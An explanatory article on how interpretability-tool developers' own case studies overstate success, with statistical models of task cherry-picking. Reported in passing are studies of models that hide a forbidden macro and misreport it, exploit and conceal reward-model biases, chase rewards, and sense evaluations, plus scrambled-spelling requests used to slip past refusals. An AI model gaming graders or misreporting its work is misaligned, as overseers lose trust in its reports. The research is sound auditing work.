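# Success-story bias when developers test their own interpretability tools

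## What is success-story bias in the testing of interpretability tools?

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes along the way, called activations, look like long lists with no obvious meaning, and interpretability is the field of research that tries to make sense of them. An interpretability tool is a method that reads or alters a network's internals to help a person or, increasingly, an AI agent understand the network's behaviour. People use these tools to investigate practical questions, such as why a chatbot gave a customer a wrong answer or whether training left it with a habit nobody intended.

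Much of the evidence that the tools work comes from case studies, which are detailed accounts of a tool being used on one such question, or task. These are usually written by the tool's developers, the people who built it. They may or may not work for the company that trained the network. Success-story bias is the gap between how well a tool does in published accounts and how well it does across all the tasks people tried, or could have tried, it on. For example, a tool might solve every task in the paper that introduced it but only one in ten of the tasks that later users bring, and both figures could be accurate.

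### Four tools

Four tools come up repeatedly in current work on language models, the networks behind chatbots.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the autoencoder takes in a list of N numbers and rebuilds it through a hidden layer of more than N units, under a constraint that keeps most of those units inactive at any moment. Researchers then treat the units, usually called features, as concepts. The features have no names, so a person or a model has to look at the inputs on which each feature is most active and write down what they share. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that performs well may fail once the data change.

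An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a language model got from one prompt to one piece of output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* by replacing parts of the model with a more readable stand-in, calculating how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output, and removing the weak links. The stand-in may reach the same output in a different way from the original model, so they also perturb features in the original and check that it responds as the graph implies. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic says in lay terms that the graphs "(partially) reveal the steps" behind an output.

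An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them in plain English. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which a model gives hints about a secret word without using it, and the oracle reads the model's activations and names the word, "tree". Such answers are hard to score, partly because an oracle can sometimes reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from the text alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists this confound among the obstacles to evaluation.

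A natural-language autoencoder uses English in place of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from two language models. A verbalizer describes an activation h in words, and a reconstructor produces a new activation ĥ from the description alone. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between them. That objective doesn't require the description to be true, and some descriptions contain false details, which the developers call confabulations.

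A computer can calculate technical scores for these tools over thousands of inputs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders recover 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance in the activations, and the best stand-in that Ameisen and colleagues built for a small 18-layer model picks the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. These scores measure how faithfully a tool reproduces a model's activations or outputs, but not whether it will help anyone find out why the chatbot went wrong. Developers use case studies to address that question. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) partly blame incentives for the lack of firmer evidence. Elsewhere in machine learning, a new method has to show gains on an established benchmark, whereas interpretability has no agreed signal of success and reviewers can accept a paper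 for its novelty alone.

### The parts of a tool test

Any test of a tool has five parts, and someone has to decide each of them. The table compares the usual arrangement with one fairly open example, in which Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on models meant to keep a secret.

| Part | The decision | Who usually makes it | In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | Whose behaviour needs explaining | The developer, among models whose internals the developer can access | Models from earlier work by Bartosz Cywiński and others |
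| Task | Which question to put to the tool | The developer | Name the secret, from the earlier work's prompts |
| Operator | Who runs the tool and reads its output | The developer, or an AI agent that the developer sets up | The developers wrote two questions per task and kept the one that did better on a separate validation set |
| Baseline | What to compare with: no tool, or a simpler method | The developer, where there is a baseline at all | Scores from the earlier work |
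| Success criterion | What counts as a right answer | The developer | Whether the oracle's answer matches the secret |

Much of this test came from outside the oracle project, although one researcher, Samuel Marks, is an author of both papers. The developers still chose which outside benchmark to borrow, and the choice of task largely determines how strong the baseline can be. The borrowed tests are auditing games, in which investigators look for a behaviour that was deliberately planted in a model. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary prompting cannot easily reveal the planted behaviours in such games, and that the games may not reflect many practical problems. On one everyday problem, spotting when a model is making things up, they found that simple prompting already did well.

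Developers have similar freedom in choosing success criteria. In another test, on models trained on bad advice, Karvonen and colleagues used a five-point scale from other work and counted a score of 2 as success. Their reason was sound, because the scale was meant for models that misbehave broadly and most of theirs misbehaved only within one narrow subject. Still, the same result will look bad to a reader who sees "2 out of 5" without that explanation and good to one who sees "success".

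### Three routes to the bias

Developers know better than anyone where their tool works, and they tend to pick tasks that suit it. Attribution graphs, for example, hold fixed a model's attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word, so they cannot explain why it drew on some words more than others. A developer who knows this will lean towards prompts where the interesting computation happens outside the attention patterns. Because this selection happens before the first run, even a complete log of attempts would not reveal it. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls the habit of studying AI systems only under ideal conditions "streetlight interpretability", which recalls the man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey by researchers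 from many of the field's main groups, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that tests on tasks that were not cherry-picked are relatively uncommon.

The bias also arises because developers operate the tool themselves and know its quirks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have learned to distrust the specific details in a description, to read for its themes, and to give more weight to a claim that recurs across neighbouring words. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracle did better on some tasks with activations from fewer words. A newcomer has to discover these things or find them by reading the paper closely. A test of what the tool can do at its best should include this skill, but other users have to run the tool without the developer. Developers also want the tool to work. A person who has spent a year on the tool and already suspects the answer is poorly placed to judge whether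 a half-right description points to it.

Some failed attempts are also never published. The largest relevant count comes from genomics, where researchers apply interpretability methods to networks that process DNA and other biological data. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025. In 86% of them, the researchers used a single interpretability method. Most papers reported one to three cases in which the method's output agreed with known biology, and typically did not disclose whether the researchers had examined other cases or whether any had failed. The three used a language model to extract these data, and one of them checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with it 98% of the time. The survey includes researchers who applied methods they had not built, and silence about failures does not prove that there were any. But a reader of a typical paper in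 the sample cannot work out a success rate, because the paper does not report how many tasks the researchers attempted.

Success-story bias can arise without dishonesty. A failed attempt is awkward to write up because the developer often cannot tell whether the tool failed, the operator asked the wrong question or the behaviour had no simple cause. Developers naturally move on to a more promising example. Zhou and colleagues regard confirmation bias as inevitable where experts judge a method's output by eye, since people notice the cases that match their expectations and dismiss the rest as noise. Publishing every failed attempt would only partly help, because the developer would still have left out the tasks that never looked worth trying and would still have been the one using the tool.

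### Existence, rate and comparative claims

How much harm the bias does depends on what a reader takes a case study to establish. Let s(t) = 1 if an investigator with the tool succeeds on task t and 0 otherwise, and let b(t) be the same investigator's result without it. An existence claim is that the tool succeeds on at least one task, which requires only a single t with s(t) = 1. A rate claim is that the tool works on a certain share of a defined population of tasks, and this share is the average of s(t) over that population. A comparative claim is that investigators do better with the tool than without it on average, meaning that the average of s(t) − b(t), the uplift, is above zero.

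Suppose, for example, that a railway's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a ticket for a Sunday train is not refundable. A team runs its new sparse autoencoder on the conversation and finds that a feature labeled "public holiday" is strongly active at the word "Sunday". They suppress the feature, the chatbot gives the right answer, and they publish an accurate account of what happened.

The account leaves out how often the tool failed and how well a colleague did without it. The team had tried the tool on twelve wrong answers. In eight cases it found nothing useful, and in three it pointed to a feature whose suppression changed nothing. A colleague with no tool spent an afternoon rewording the customers' questions and explained five of the twelve, including the Sunday refund. The tool's success rate is therefore one in twelve, and its uplift is negative. The published account could have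 been word for word the same if the team had solved all twelve and the colleague none, so it supports the existence claim but isn't evidence for or against the other two.

Even the claim that the tool can find the cause of a mistake needs some care. Lee and colleagues point out that an intervention on one feature often affects several behaviours, and that several features can appear to drive the same behaviour. If suppressing an unrelated feature also repairs the refund answer, the team has found a way to disturb the chatbot but may not have found the cause of its mistake. Once the team has ruled this out, the case study is decent evidence that the tool can find such a cause.

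*Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, a 2020 workshop paper by Morcos and Leavitt, argued that interpretability research relied on vivid pictures and single examples and seldom made claims that a result could prove wrong. One of its cautionary cases was saliency maps, heatmaps that are supposed to mark the parts of an image behind a network's decision. When other researchers reset all of a network's parameters, erasing what it had learned, many of the methods still produced nearly the same maps. Morcos and Leavitt also held that proof that something exists is typically a weak result, unless there is context to give it meaning or strong prior evidence that the thing does not exist. So one well-documented success is informative when informed people doubt that any tool could trace a certain kind of error to its source. After ten such accounts that doubt is gone, and a prospective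 user needs to know how often the tool succeeds.

Their remedy was to make a hypothesis specific enough to identify an experiment and the outcome that would refute it. Developers can do the same with claims about a tool. No outcome on the railway's chatbot could refute the claim "This tool helps with debugging." A refutable claim might be that, on forty wrong answers drawn at random from last month's logs, investigators with the tool will find a cause and confirm it by intervention more often than equally skilled investigators who have the same time but no tool.

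## What do developers' own case studies show, and what do they leave out?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, has published some of the most detailed case studies of interpretability tools. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. Ameisen and colleagues introduced the method in a paper published the same day, and most of the authors worked on both papers.

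One case concerns the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the whole association. The attribution graph contained both a path from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to "Austin" and a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the longer route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if Haiku had no separate step for the state, so the case is good evidence that attribution graphs can find a real intermediate step.

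### A success rate of about a quarter

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They add that this figure is hard to determine precisely, and that the paper presents only successful cases, a sample biased by the limits of the tools. Most of the genomics papers that Zhou and colleagues surveyed made no comparable disclosure.

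Still, a prospective user can't treat the quarter as a success rate. Lindsey and colleagues don't say how many prompts they tried or how they chose them, and the people who judged what counted as "satisfying" had built the tool and were looking for something interesting. A user with an ordinary question should expect less than a quarter if the prompts were mostly ones that seemed likely to work, but might do better if they were mostly unusually ambitious. The figure also comes from expert users. Lindsey and colleagues write that a researcher with a trained eye can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, but that the interface takes some time to learn.

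The figure also doesn't measure uplift, which would require someone to attempt the same prompts without the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues ask whether the case studies revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed. Their subjective answer is yes, and they note that they didn't preregister hypotheses or run a blinded comparison.

The researchers' best-known surprise came from a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although they had expected Haiku to improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit".

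Anthropic's researchers found features for a planned rhyme word in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the tool's dictionary may lack a feature for the planned word, or that Haiku may not always plan. The case study can't distinguish between a failure of the tool and a fact about Haiku. A reader who remembers only that "Claude plans its rhymes" therefore misses that the evidence came from only some of the poems.

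### Where the graphs fail

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so Ameisen and colleagues focused on case studies in which attention was not central to the computation. They found that this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless" for many other prompts.

One such prompt was a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the choice to a feature active on the words after "(B)", but it left out how Haiku identified 1945 as the right year.

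Another failure involved a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, which Haiku refused. The stand-in model behind the graph reproduced Haiku's activations poorly on this text, so nearly all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes, placeholders for whatever the stand-in fails to capture. The researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. People write this sort of text on purpose to sneak harmful requests past chatbots, so a safety investigator may well run into the same problem.

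A graph also shows only active features, but an inactive feature can matter just as much. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku made something up, an investigator needs to know what kept the "can't answer" features off, but the graph leaves those features out by default. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This comparison works well when the investigator already suspects that an inactive feature is the cause.

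These failures depend on the type of task, so the one-quarter figure would change with the mix of questions. A user who mostly investigates disguised requests could get much worse results, even if the published cases are sound.

The checks on the successful cases also vary in strength. Lindsey and colleagues followed good practice by fixing their labels and groupings of features before measuring the effects of perturbing them. But their procedure guaranteed that some of these effects would agree with the graph, so they put most weight on changes in Haiku's actual output. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried a perturbation at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect. Their graphs predicted effects reasonably well a few layers later, but much worse many layers later. A "validated" mechanism is therefore roughly right. Lindsey and colleagues are similarly cautious about safety.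 They write that if their method found no sign of danger in a model, that would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because they might easily have missed the problem.

Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly closed the attention gap. A model's attention heads, which move information between words, score each pair of positions in a text. Kamath and colleagues split this score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. When they returned to the question about the war, they found heads that favoured words carrying a "correct answer" feature. Haiku's answer changed when they suppressed that feature on option B and added it to a wrong option.

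Ameisen and colleagues described the failure precisely enough that developers could design the next version of the tool to fix it. A list of successes would have been much less useful. However, a method built to fix a failure on a known prompt would be expected to do well on that prompt, and the evidence for the new version again consists of case studies.

### Case studies from a safety audit

Several of the cases Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to test their natural-language autoencoders came from Anthropic's pre-release model audits. This gave them less freedom to pick easy questions, because auditors have to deal with whatever odd behaviour turns up. The developers still chose which of these episodes to write about.

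Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. In one transcript with a Russian answer, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user's word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then searched the descriptions for five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language, for names of languages. The language of the eventual reply came up persistently, long before the reply, while other foreign languages hardly came up.

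This pattern led the team to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This case is the strongest, because the search could have found nothing and the evidence comes from outside the tool. It doesn't quite prove that the faulty examples caused the behaviour. Retraining the model without them would test this more directly.

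In another case, the auditors gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer while reading the question and relied on that, though its silence could be read as deception. They mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to hide it. An attribution graph supported the main reading, since features for "ends in 91" were active before the calculator had returned anything. The graph is a separate method, though some of the people who developed it also worked on the autoencoder, and it bears more on the early calculation than on intent.

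The tool sometimes contributed less than a reader might assume. In a behaviour the team called answer thrashing, Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave a wrong answer, such as 48, while its working kept arriving at 24. Before using the autoencoder to investigate, the researchers already suspected that the model had memorised the problem with a wrong answer, so the autoencoder's descriptions may have strengthened that hypothesis but didn't produce it.

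Some of the autoencoder's readings can hardly be checked. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, used a macro in a task that forbade macros and added a line to its script declaring that it had used none. The autoencoder described the model as reasoning about how to mislead whoever graded the task. The model's written output contained no such reasoning, and there is no independent record of what it thought. To study the question in a more controlled setting, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the edited text back into activations, and used the difference to steer the model. It gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered in a random direction.

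The reward experiment is better designed than a similar one on the carrot couplet, where the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and obtained lines about mice. Because the edit contained the word "mouse", it might just have made that word more likely. The intervention also worked only about half the time, and some of the results were garbled. But an outsider would struggle to repeat the reward experiment, because small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

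All these readings depend on descriptions that often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Their advice to trust themes and repeated claims has some support. On ordinary text, broad claims were true more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were true more often than claims that appeared once. But they could show this only for claims about the text itself, because those can be checked against the text. The claims that matter in an audit are about what the model believes or intends, and the advice may not hold for them.

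The developers went beyond single examples without needing to know the model's beliefs. They counted how often the autoencoder's descriptions showed that Opus 4.6 suspected a test, and compared tests with ordinary use. The rate was 4% (2 of 50) in transcripts of ordinary coding sessions and rose above 5% on 10 of 16 sets of test questions. The model openly voiced suspicion at that rate on only one set, where the autoencoder detected it less often than plain reading did. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic tended to lower the rate in the descriptions. This is better evidence than a striking quotation, because it rests on many transcripts and the tests might not have shown a higher rate than ordinary use. It supports comparisons between tests, but it doesn't show how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

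### An auditing test on one model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the autoencoder helps an investigator complete an entire investigation. They used a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku from earlier work led by Samuel Marks, one of their co-authors. The earlier team had trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models share 52 strange biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught the variant to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

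An AI agent had to find the root cause. It succeeded if its report established that the variant knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. Noticing the chocolate wasn't enough. Agents with the natural-language autoencoder could succeed without access to any of the variant's training data, and the tool also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of that data. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the fictional study, search alone worked well and the natural-language autoencoder added nothing. The natural-language autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any setup.

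Unlike a case study, the comparison has real baselines, but the developers' knowledge still influenced it at several points. They trained the autoencoder on a layer near the middle of the network, where Lindsey and colleagues had already located a feature for reward-model bias. Output from autoencoders they trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. They also adapted an existing grading scheme, which they thought gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. Two of the developers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the scheme until its grades matched theirs, then froze it and applied it to every run. They disclose all of these decisions, and each is defensible, but together they mean the test measures what the tool can do when its developers set it up for a case whose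 solution they know.

The larger limit is that the test uses only one misaligned model. Repeated runs measure how reliably an agent solves this task, but they don't measure how many other hidden behaviours it would find. In the earlier notation, the runs give a good estimate of s(t) and b(t) for a single t.

### Guessing without the tool

The published case studies had no comparable baseline until *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) supplied one. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on the natural-language autoencoder. The baseline is a small guessing test, reported in an appendix, of whether the tool had been necessary to think of the explanations. It is separate from the paper's main experiment, which found no uplift from tools of this kind on everyday behaviours.

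They described four behaviours from the autoencoder paper but left out the causes. For each description, they asked two older Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, for the five most likely explanations, ten times per model. Another model then judged which guess, if any, was the first to match the published cause.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: within three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: within three |
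|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in another language | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignores the rigged calculator | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Plans a rhyme ahead | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeats a wrong answer against its own working | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Across the four behaviours, and without seeing any activations, Opus 4.1 named the published cause within three guesses in 38 of 40 samples and Opus 4.5 did so in 36 of 40.

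The test has two weaknesses. Karvonen and colleagues knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, so they could have included hints by accident. They also chose older models so that neither could have been trained on the autoencoder paper, but this precaution doesn't cover the rhyme, because Lindsey and colleagues had published the same finding, on the same couplet, more than a year before. Opus 4.5, the newer model, made the right first guess much more often, and training on that earlier paper may be part of the reason.

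Even so, the result shows that readers give the tool too much credit if they assume nobody would have had the same ideas without it. Suppose the tool succeeded on all four tasks, so that s(t) = 1 each time, and use the share of correct guesses within three tries as a proxy for b(t). The tool's lead is then between 0 and 0.4, depending on the task and the model. This comparison favors the guesser, because a list of three guesses doesn't identify the right one.

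The guessing test doesn't show that the tool's readings were wrong, because an obvious explanation can be correct. The faulty training examples behind the Russian answers existed whether or not a language model could have guessed at them. The test also doesn't show that using the tool wasted time, since an auditor with several plausible ideas still has to decide which to pursue.

Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could nearly always produce a roughly correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, a tool would be most useful for telling good guesses from bad ones, a use they think deserves more attention. This is only a forecast, and four published cases are a poor sample for testing it. Developers probably prefer to publish cases whose causes make sense to readers once explained, and those causes are easier to guess. Stranger causes, where a tool might have a much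 larger advantage, are also harder to confirm and so less likely to be published.

### What the examples are good for

Lindsey and colleagues offer the most forceful defence of case studies. They think qualitative investigation is the best way to judge a method, just as people judge a microscope by the discoveries it makes possible. They argue that researchers are still looking for the basic concepts of interpretability, and that those who test only hypotheses chosen in advance will miss mechanisms nobody has thought of. The couplet study supports them on this point. They expected to find improvisation but found evidence of planning, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation for the result.

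Examples also teach people how to use a tool in ways that a table of success rates would not. A reader who has followed the calculator case knows to check where a word like "deception" appears in a transcript before treating it as evidence of a plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they included their case studies to familiarise readers with the descriptions and to give initial evidence that the descriptions are valid. They present broader tests separately.

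Examples become a problem when a field relies mainly on them to choose between tools. Developers who compete on their best examples will improve their tools' best results, but a safety auditor needs to know how the tools perform in average and bad cases. If developers also choose their own measures, each can pick one that favors their tool. Interventions such as the Sacramento swap answer part of this criticism because they test an explanation against something other than the researcher's intuition, but they don't show how often the tool produces an explanation to test.

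In genomics, researchers can check whether good examples reflect a method's overall performance, because biologists already know many of the sites on DNA where particular proteins bind and can count how many a method recovers. Zhou and colleagues found that good-looking examples were easy to find even on hard tasks where recovery of the known sites was close to zero. Researchers who study language models seldom have such a list of right answers, so they could have the same problem without being able to tell.

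The microscope comparison also depends on wide use, because people trust a microscope after many others, including some with no stake in it, have examined their own specimens with it. Until interpretability tools have been tested that way, developers can make their case studies much more informative with little extra work. Before opening the tool, they could ask a language model for its ten best explanations of the behaviour and save the list. They could also log every prompt they try and how each attempt ended. With such a log, Lindsey and colleagues could have replaced "about a quarter" with a count, and the saved list would have let readers see which successes went beyond the model's guesses.

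## How far can the choice of tasks inflate a result?

How much a developer gains by choosing tasks depends mainly on how many tasks they tried and how much the results vary from task to task. Developers seldom publish either number, so the examples below use made-up but plausible scores and task counts. The examples show how the bias behaves, but they don't estimate its size for any real tool.

### Ten successes and no denominator

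Suppose a developer publishes ten case studies, all of them successes. The tool's success rate was 100% if the developer tried ten tasks, 10% if they tried 100, and 1% if they tried 1,000. A reader who doesn't know how many tasks were tried can conclude only that the rate is above zero. Even a rough upper limit would help, because a reader who is sure that the developer tried no more than 200 tasks can conclude that the tool solved at least 5% of them.

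Suppose someone draws 20 tasks at random from a defined population, such as a chatbot's wrong answers from last month, and the tool solves 5. The best estimate of its success rate is 25%, but because the sample is small, the standard exact calculation gives a wide 95% interval, from about 9% to 49%. If the true rate were below 9%, the tool would solve five or more of the 20 tasks less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were above 49%, solving five or fewer would be just as rare. With 25 successes on 100 random tasks, the interval would narrow to about 17% to 35%.

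In this example, the five successes are far more informative to a prospective user than the ten, even though they look less impressive. The random draw matters as much as the count, because if the developer had picked twenty tasks that looked suitable, the same calculation would give a success rate for tasks that look suitable to the developer. Lindsey and colleagues' "about a quarter" has no such interval because they gave no denominator.

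### The best four of twelve

The choice of tasks can also make a tool appear better than a rival when it isn't. Suppose tools A and B are equally good on average but usually score differently on any single task. Across all tasks, A's score minus B's follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The two scores are then within 10 points of each other on about two thirds of tasks.

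A's developer tries both tools on twelve tasks. A typical set of differences, in order, would be:

+16, +11, +8, +5, +3, +1, −1, −3, −5, −8, −11, −16

Suppose tools A and B are compared on twelve tasks, and the differences between their scores average zero. A's developer reports only A's best four tasks, where A leads by an average of 10 points. B's developer could report the four at the other end and truthfully claim a 10-point lead for B. Neither paper would include the middle four tasks, where A and B are about level. Someone who read both papers would see accurate results pointing in opposite directions and have no way to choose between the tools.

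The list is typical in that each number is the rounded average for its rank (largest, second largest and so on) across repeated sets of twelve normal draws. The top four average about 1.02 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 10.2 points. Something similar can happen with real data. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) found that a researcher free to choose four datasets could have presented 46% of 13 forecasting methods as the best.

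Selection can even reverse the true order. If A were really 5 points worse than B on average, every number in the list would drop by 5, and A's best four tasks would still show a 5-point lead. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this kind of reversal for chatbots. A weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because the weaker family's provider could test several versions privately and publish the best.

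An ordinary significance test doesn't protect the reader, because it assumes that the tasks are a random sample. In the example, four random tasks would show an average lead above about 8 points only 5% of the time, so a 10-point lead passes the usual threshold. Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, found mathematically that requiring more tasks can make the problem worse. If A's developer reports the best 40 of 120 tasks, the expected lead is still about 11 points, but the threshold for significance falls below 3 points.

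*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) made a useless classification method look good by reporting its results on only twenty hand-picked datasets. It notes that outsiders have essentially no way to know whether researchers chose such a subset before or after seeing the results.

### The general formula

Let μ be A's true average lead over all tasks and σ the standard deviation of the differences. The developer tries n tasks and reports the best k. Let c(k, n) be the expected average of the k largest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then:

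expected published lead = μ + c(k, n) × σ

The table applies the formula to two equally good tools (μ = 0) when the developer reports the best four tasks. The leads are again illustrative and are rounded to whole points.

| Tasks tried | c(4, n) | Lead if σ = 5 | Lead if σ = 10 | Lead if σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| 12 | 1.02 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 1.33 | 7 | 13 | 27 |
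| 40 | 1.69 | 8 | 17 | 34 |

The first few discarded tasks inflate the result the most. With σ = 10, going from four tasks to eight adds about 7 points, while going from twenty to forty adds less than 4. A developer can therefore produce a misleading lead without a large search, and may not think of dropping four unpromising examples as a search at all.

The choice of tasks can inflate a result in direct proportion to how much results vary between tasks. If two tools do almost equally well on every task, choosing among the tasks can do little to favor either one. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, note that the performance of computational methods usually varies a great deal between datasets. The performance of interpretability tools may vary at least as much, since attribution graphs can expose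 an intermediate step on one prompt and be useless on the next.

A reader who doesn't know n can calculate how large it would have to be for selection alone to produce the reported lead. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, take this approach to leaderboards, where a company may have tested many versions of a model in private. They calculate how many hidden versions a published margin could withstand, rather than estimating how many there were. In our example, with σ = 10, a developer with no real advantage would have to try between 25 and 30 tasks to expect a 15-point lead on the best four. A 30-point lead would take more than a thousand. Few teams could work through that many tasks by hand, so selection would be a poor explanation for a lead of that size. But the reader needs some idea of the spread, because with σ = 20 the same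 30-point lead takes only 25 to 30 tasks.

### Running the same tasks again

If a sceptical colleague repeats A's four published tasks, how much of the 10-point lead remains depends on why the differences varied.

Some of the variation is measurement noise. An AI agent may follow a different line of inquiry each time, and a grader may mark the same report differently on another day. The rest is real, because A suits some tasks better than B does. The developer picked four tasks on which A had a large measured lead, so on average both the noise and the real differences favoured A. In the re-run, the noise is new and averages zero, but the tasks still suit A.

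The variance σ² is the sum of τ², the variance of the real differences, and ν², the variance of the noise. The share that comes from the tasks is ρ = τ²/σ². On average, a re-run on the same tasks keeps that share of the inflation.

| Test | Expected lead | If noise is half the variance | If noise is four fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published best four of twelve | μ + c(4, 12) × σ | 10 | 10 |
| Same four tasks, run again | μ + ρ × c(4, 12) × σ | 5 | 2 |
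| New tasks drawn at random | μ | 0 | 0 |

Statisticians call this shrinkage regression to the mean. A review of health research, *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, describes corrections that work the same way. They predict a patient's second measurement by pulling the first towards the population average, by an amount that depends on the correlation between the two measurements. In the tool example, that correlation is ρ. In an example from *Regressive research*, which criticises this kind of selection in psychology, the quarter of cases that scored lowest on one measure averaged 1.28 standard deviations below the mean on that measure but only 0.35 below on the other.

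The half-and-half split is a convenient assumption. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance into the same two parts for pairs of language models and finds that noise from re-running a model is usually the larger part. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half of that due to re-running. The variance due to questions was therefore less than a quarter of that due to re-running, which puts ρ below one fifth, so less than 2 of the 10 points would remain after a re-run. But all of Wang's data come from tests that score answers for correctness, and the balance could be different for investigations with interpretability tools.

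A low-noise test is more misleading than a noisy one. If each tool gives the same output on every run and a computer does the grading, the colleague will reproduce the full 10 points, which would look like a successful replication even though neither tool is better on average. Repeating the original tasks can remove only the noise, so exposing the selection requires new tasks.

The lead that survives a re-run is real, because A does better on those four tasks. Wang makes a similar point, that re-run noise is the only kind that matters to people who care only about one fixed set of questions. Other users can benefit from A's strength only if they can tell in advance which tasks it suits. The developer could propose a rule, such as that A does better on short prompts, and test it on new short prompts.

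The tester also needs enough new tasks. The average lead on four new tasks has a standard error of 5 points, so 95% of the time it would fall between about −10 and +10, and a tester could see the lead "confirmed" by chance. Twenty new tasks would narrow that range to about 4 points either side of zero. Komiyama and Maehara propose an inspector who compares the published results with a fresh random sample. In their test on real data, an inspector with five randomly drawn datasets detected the selection in 959 of 1,000 trials. But their imaginary reporter had picked the best 5 of 66 datasets to promote a method that was worse on average, so the gap between the published results and the fresh sample was much larger than in the present example.

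### Which way the assumptions err

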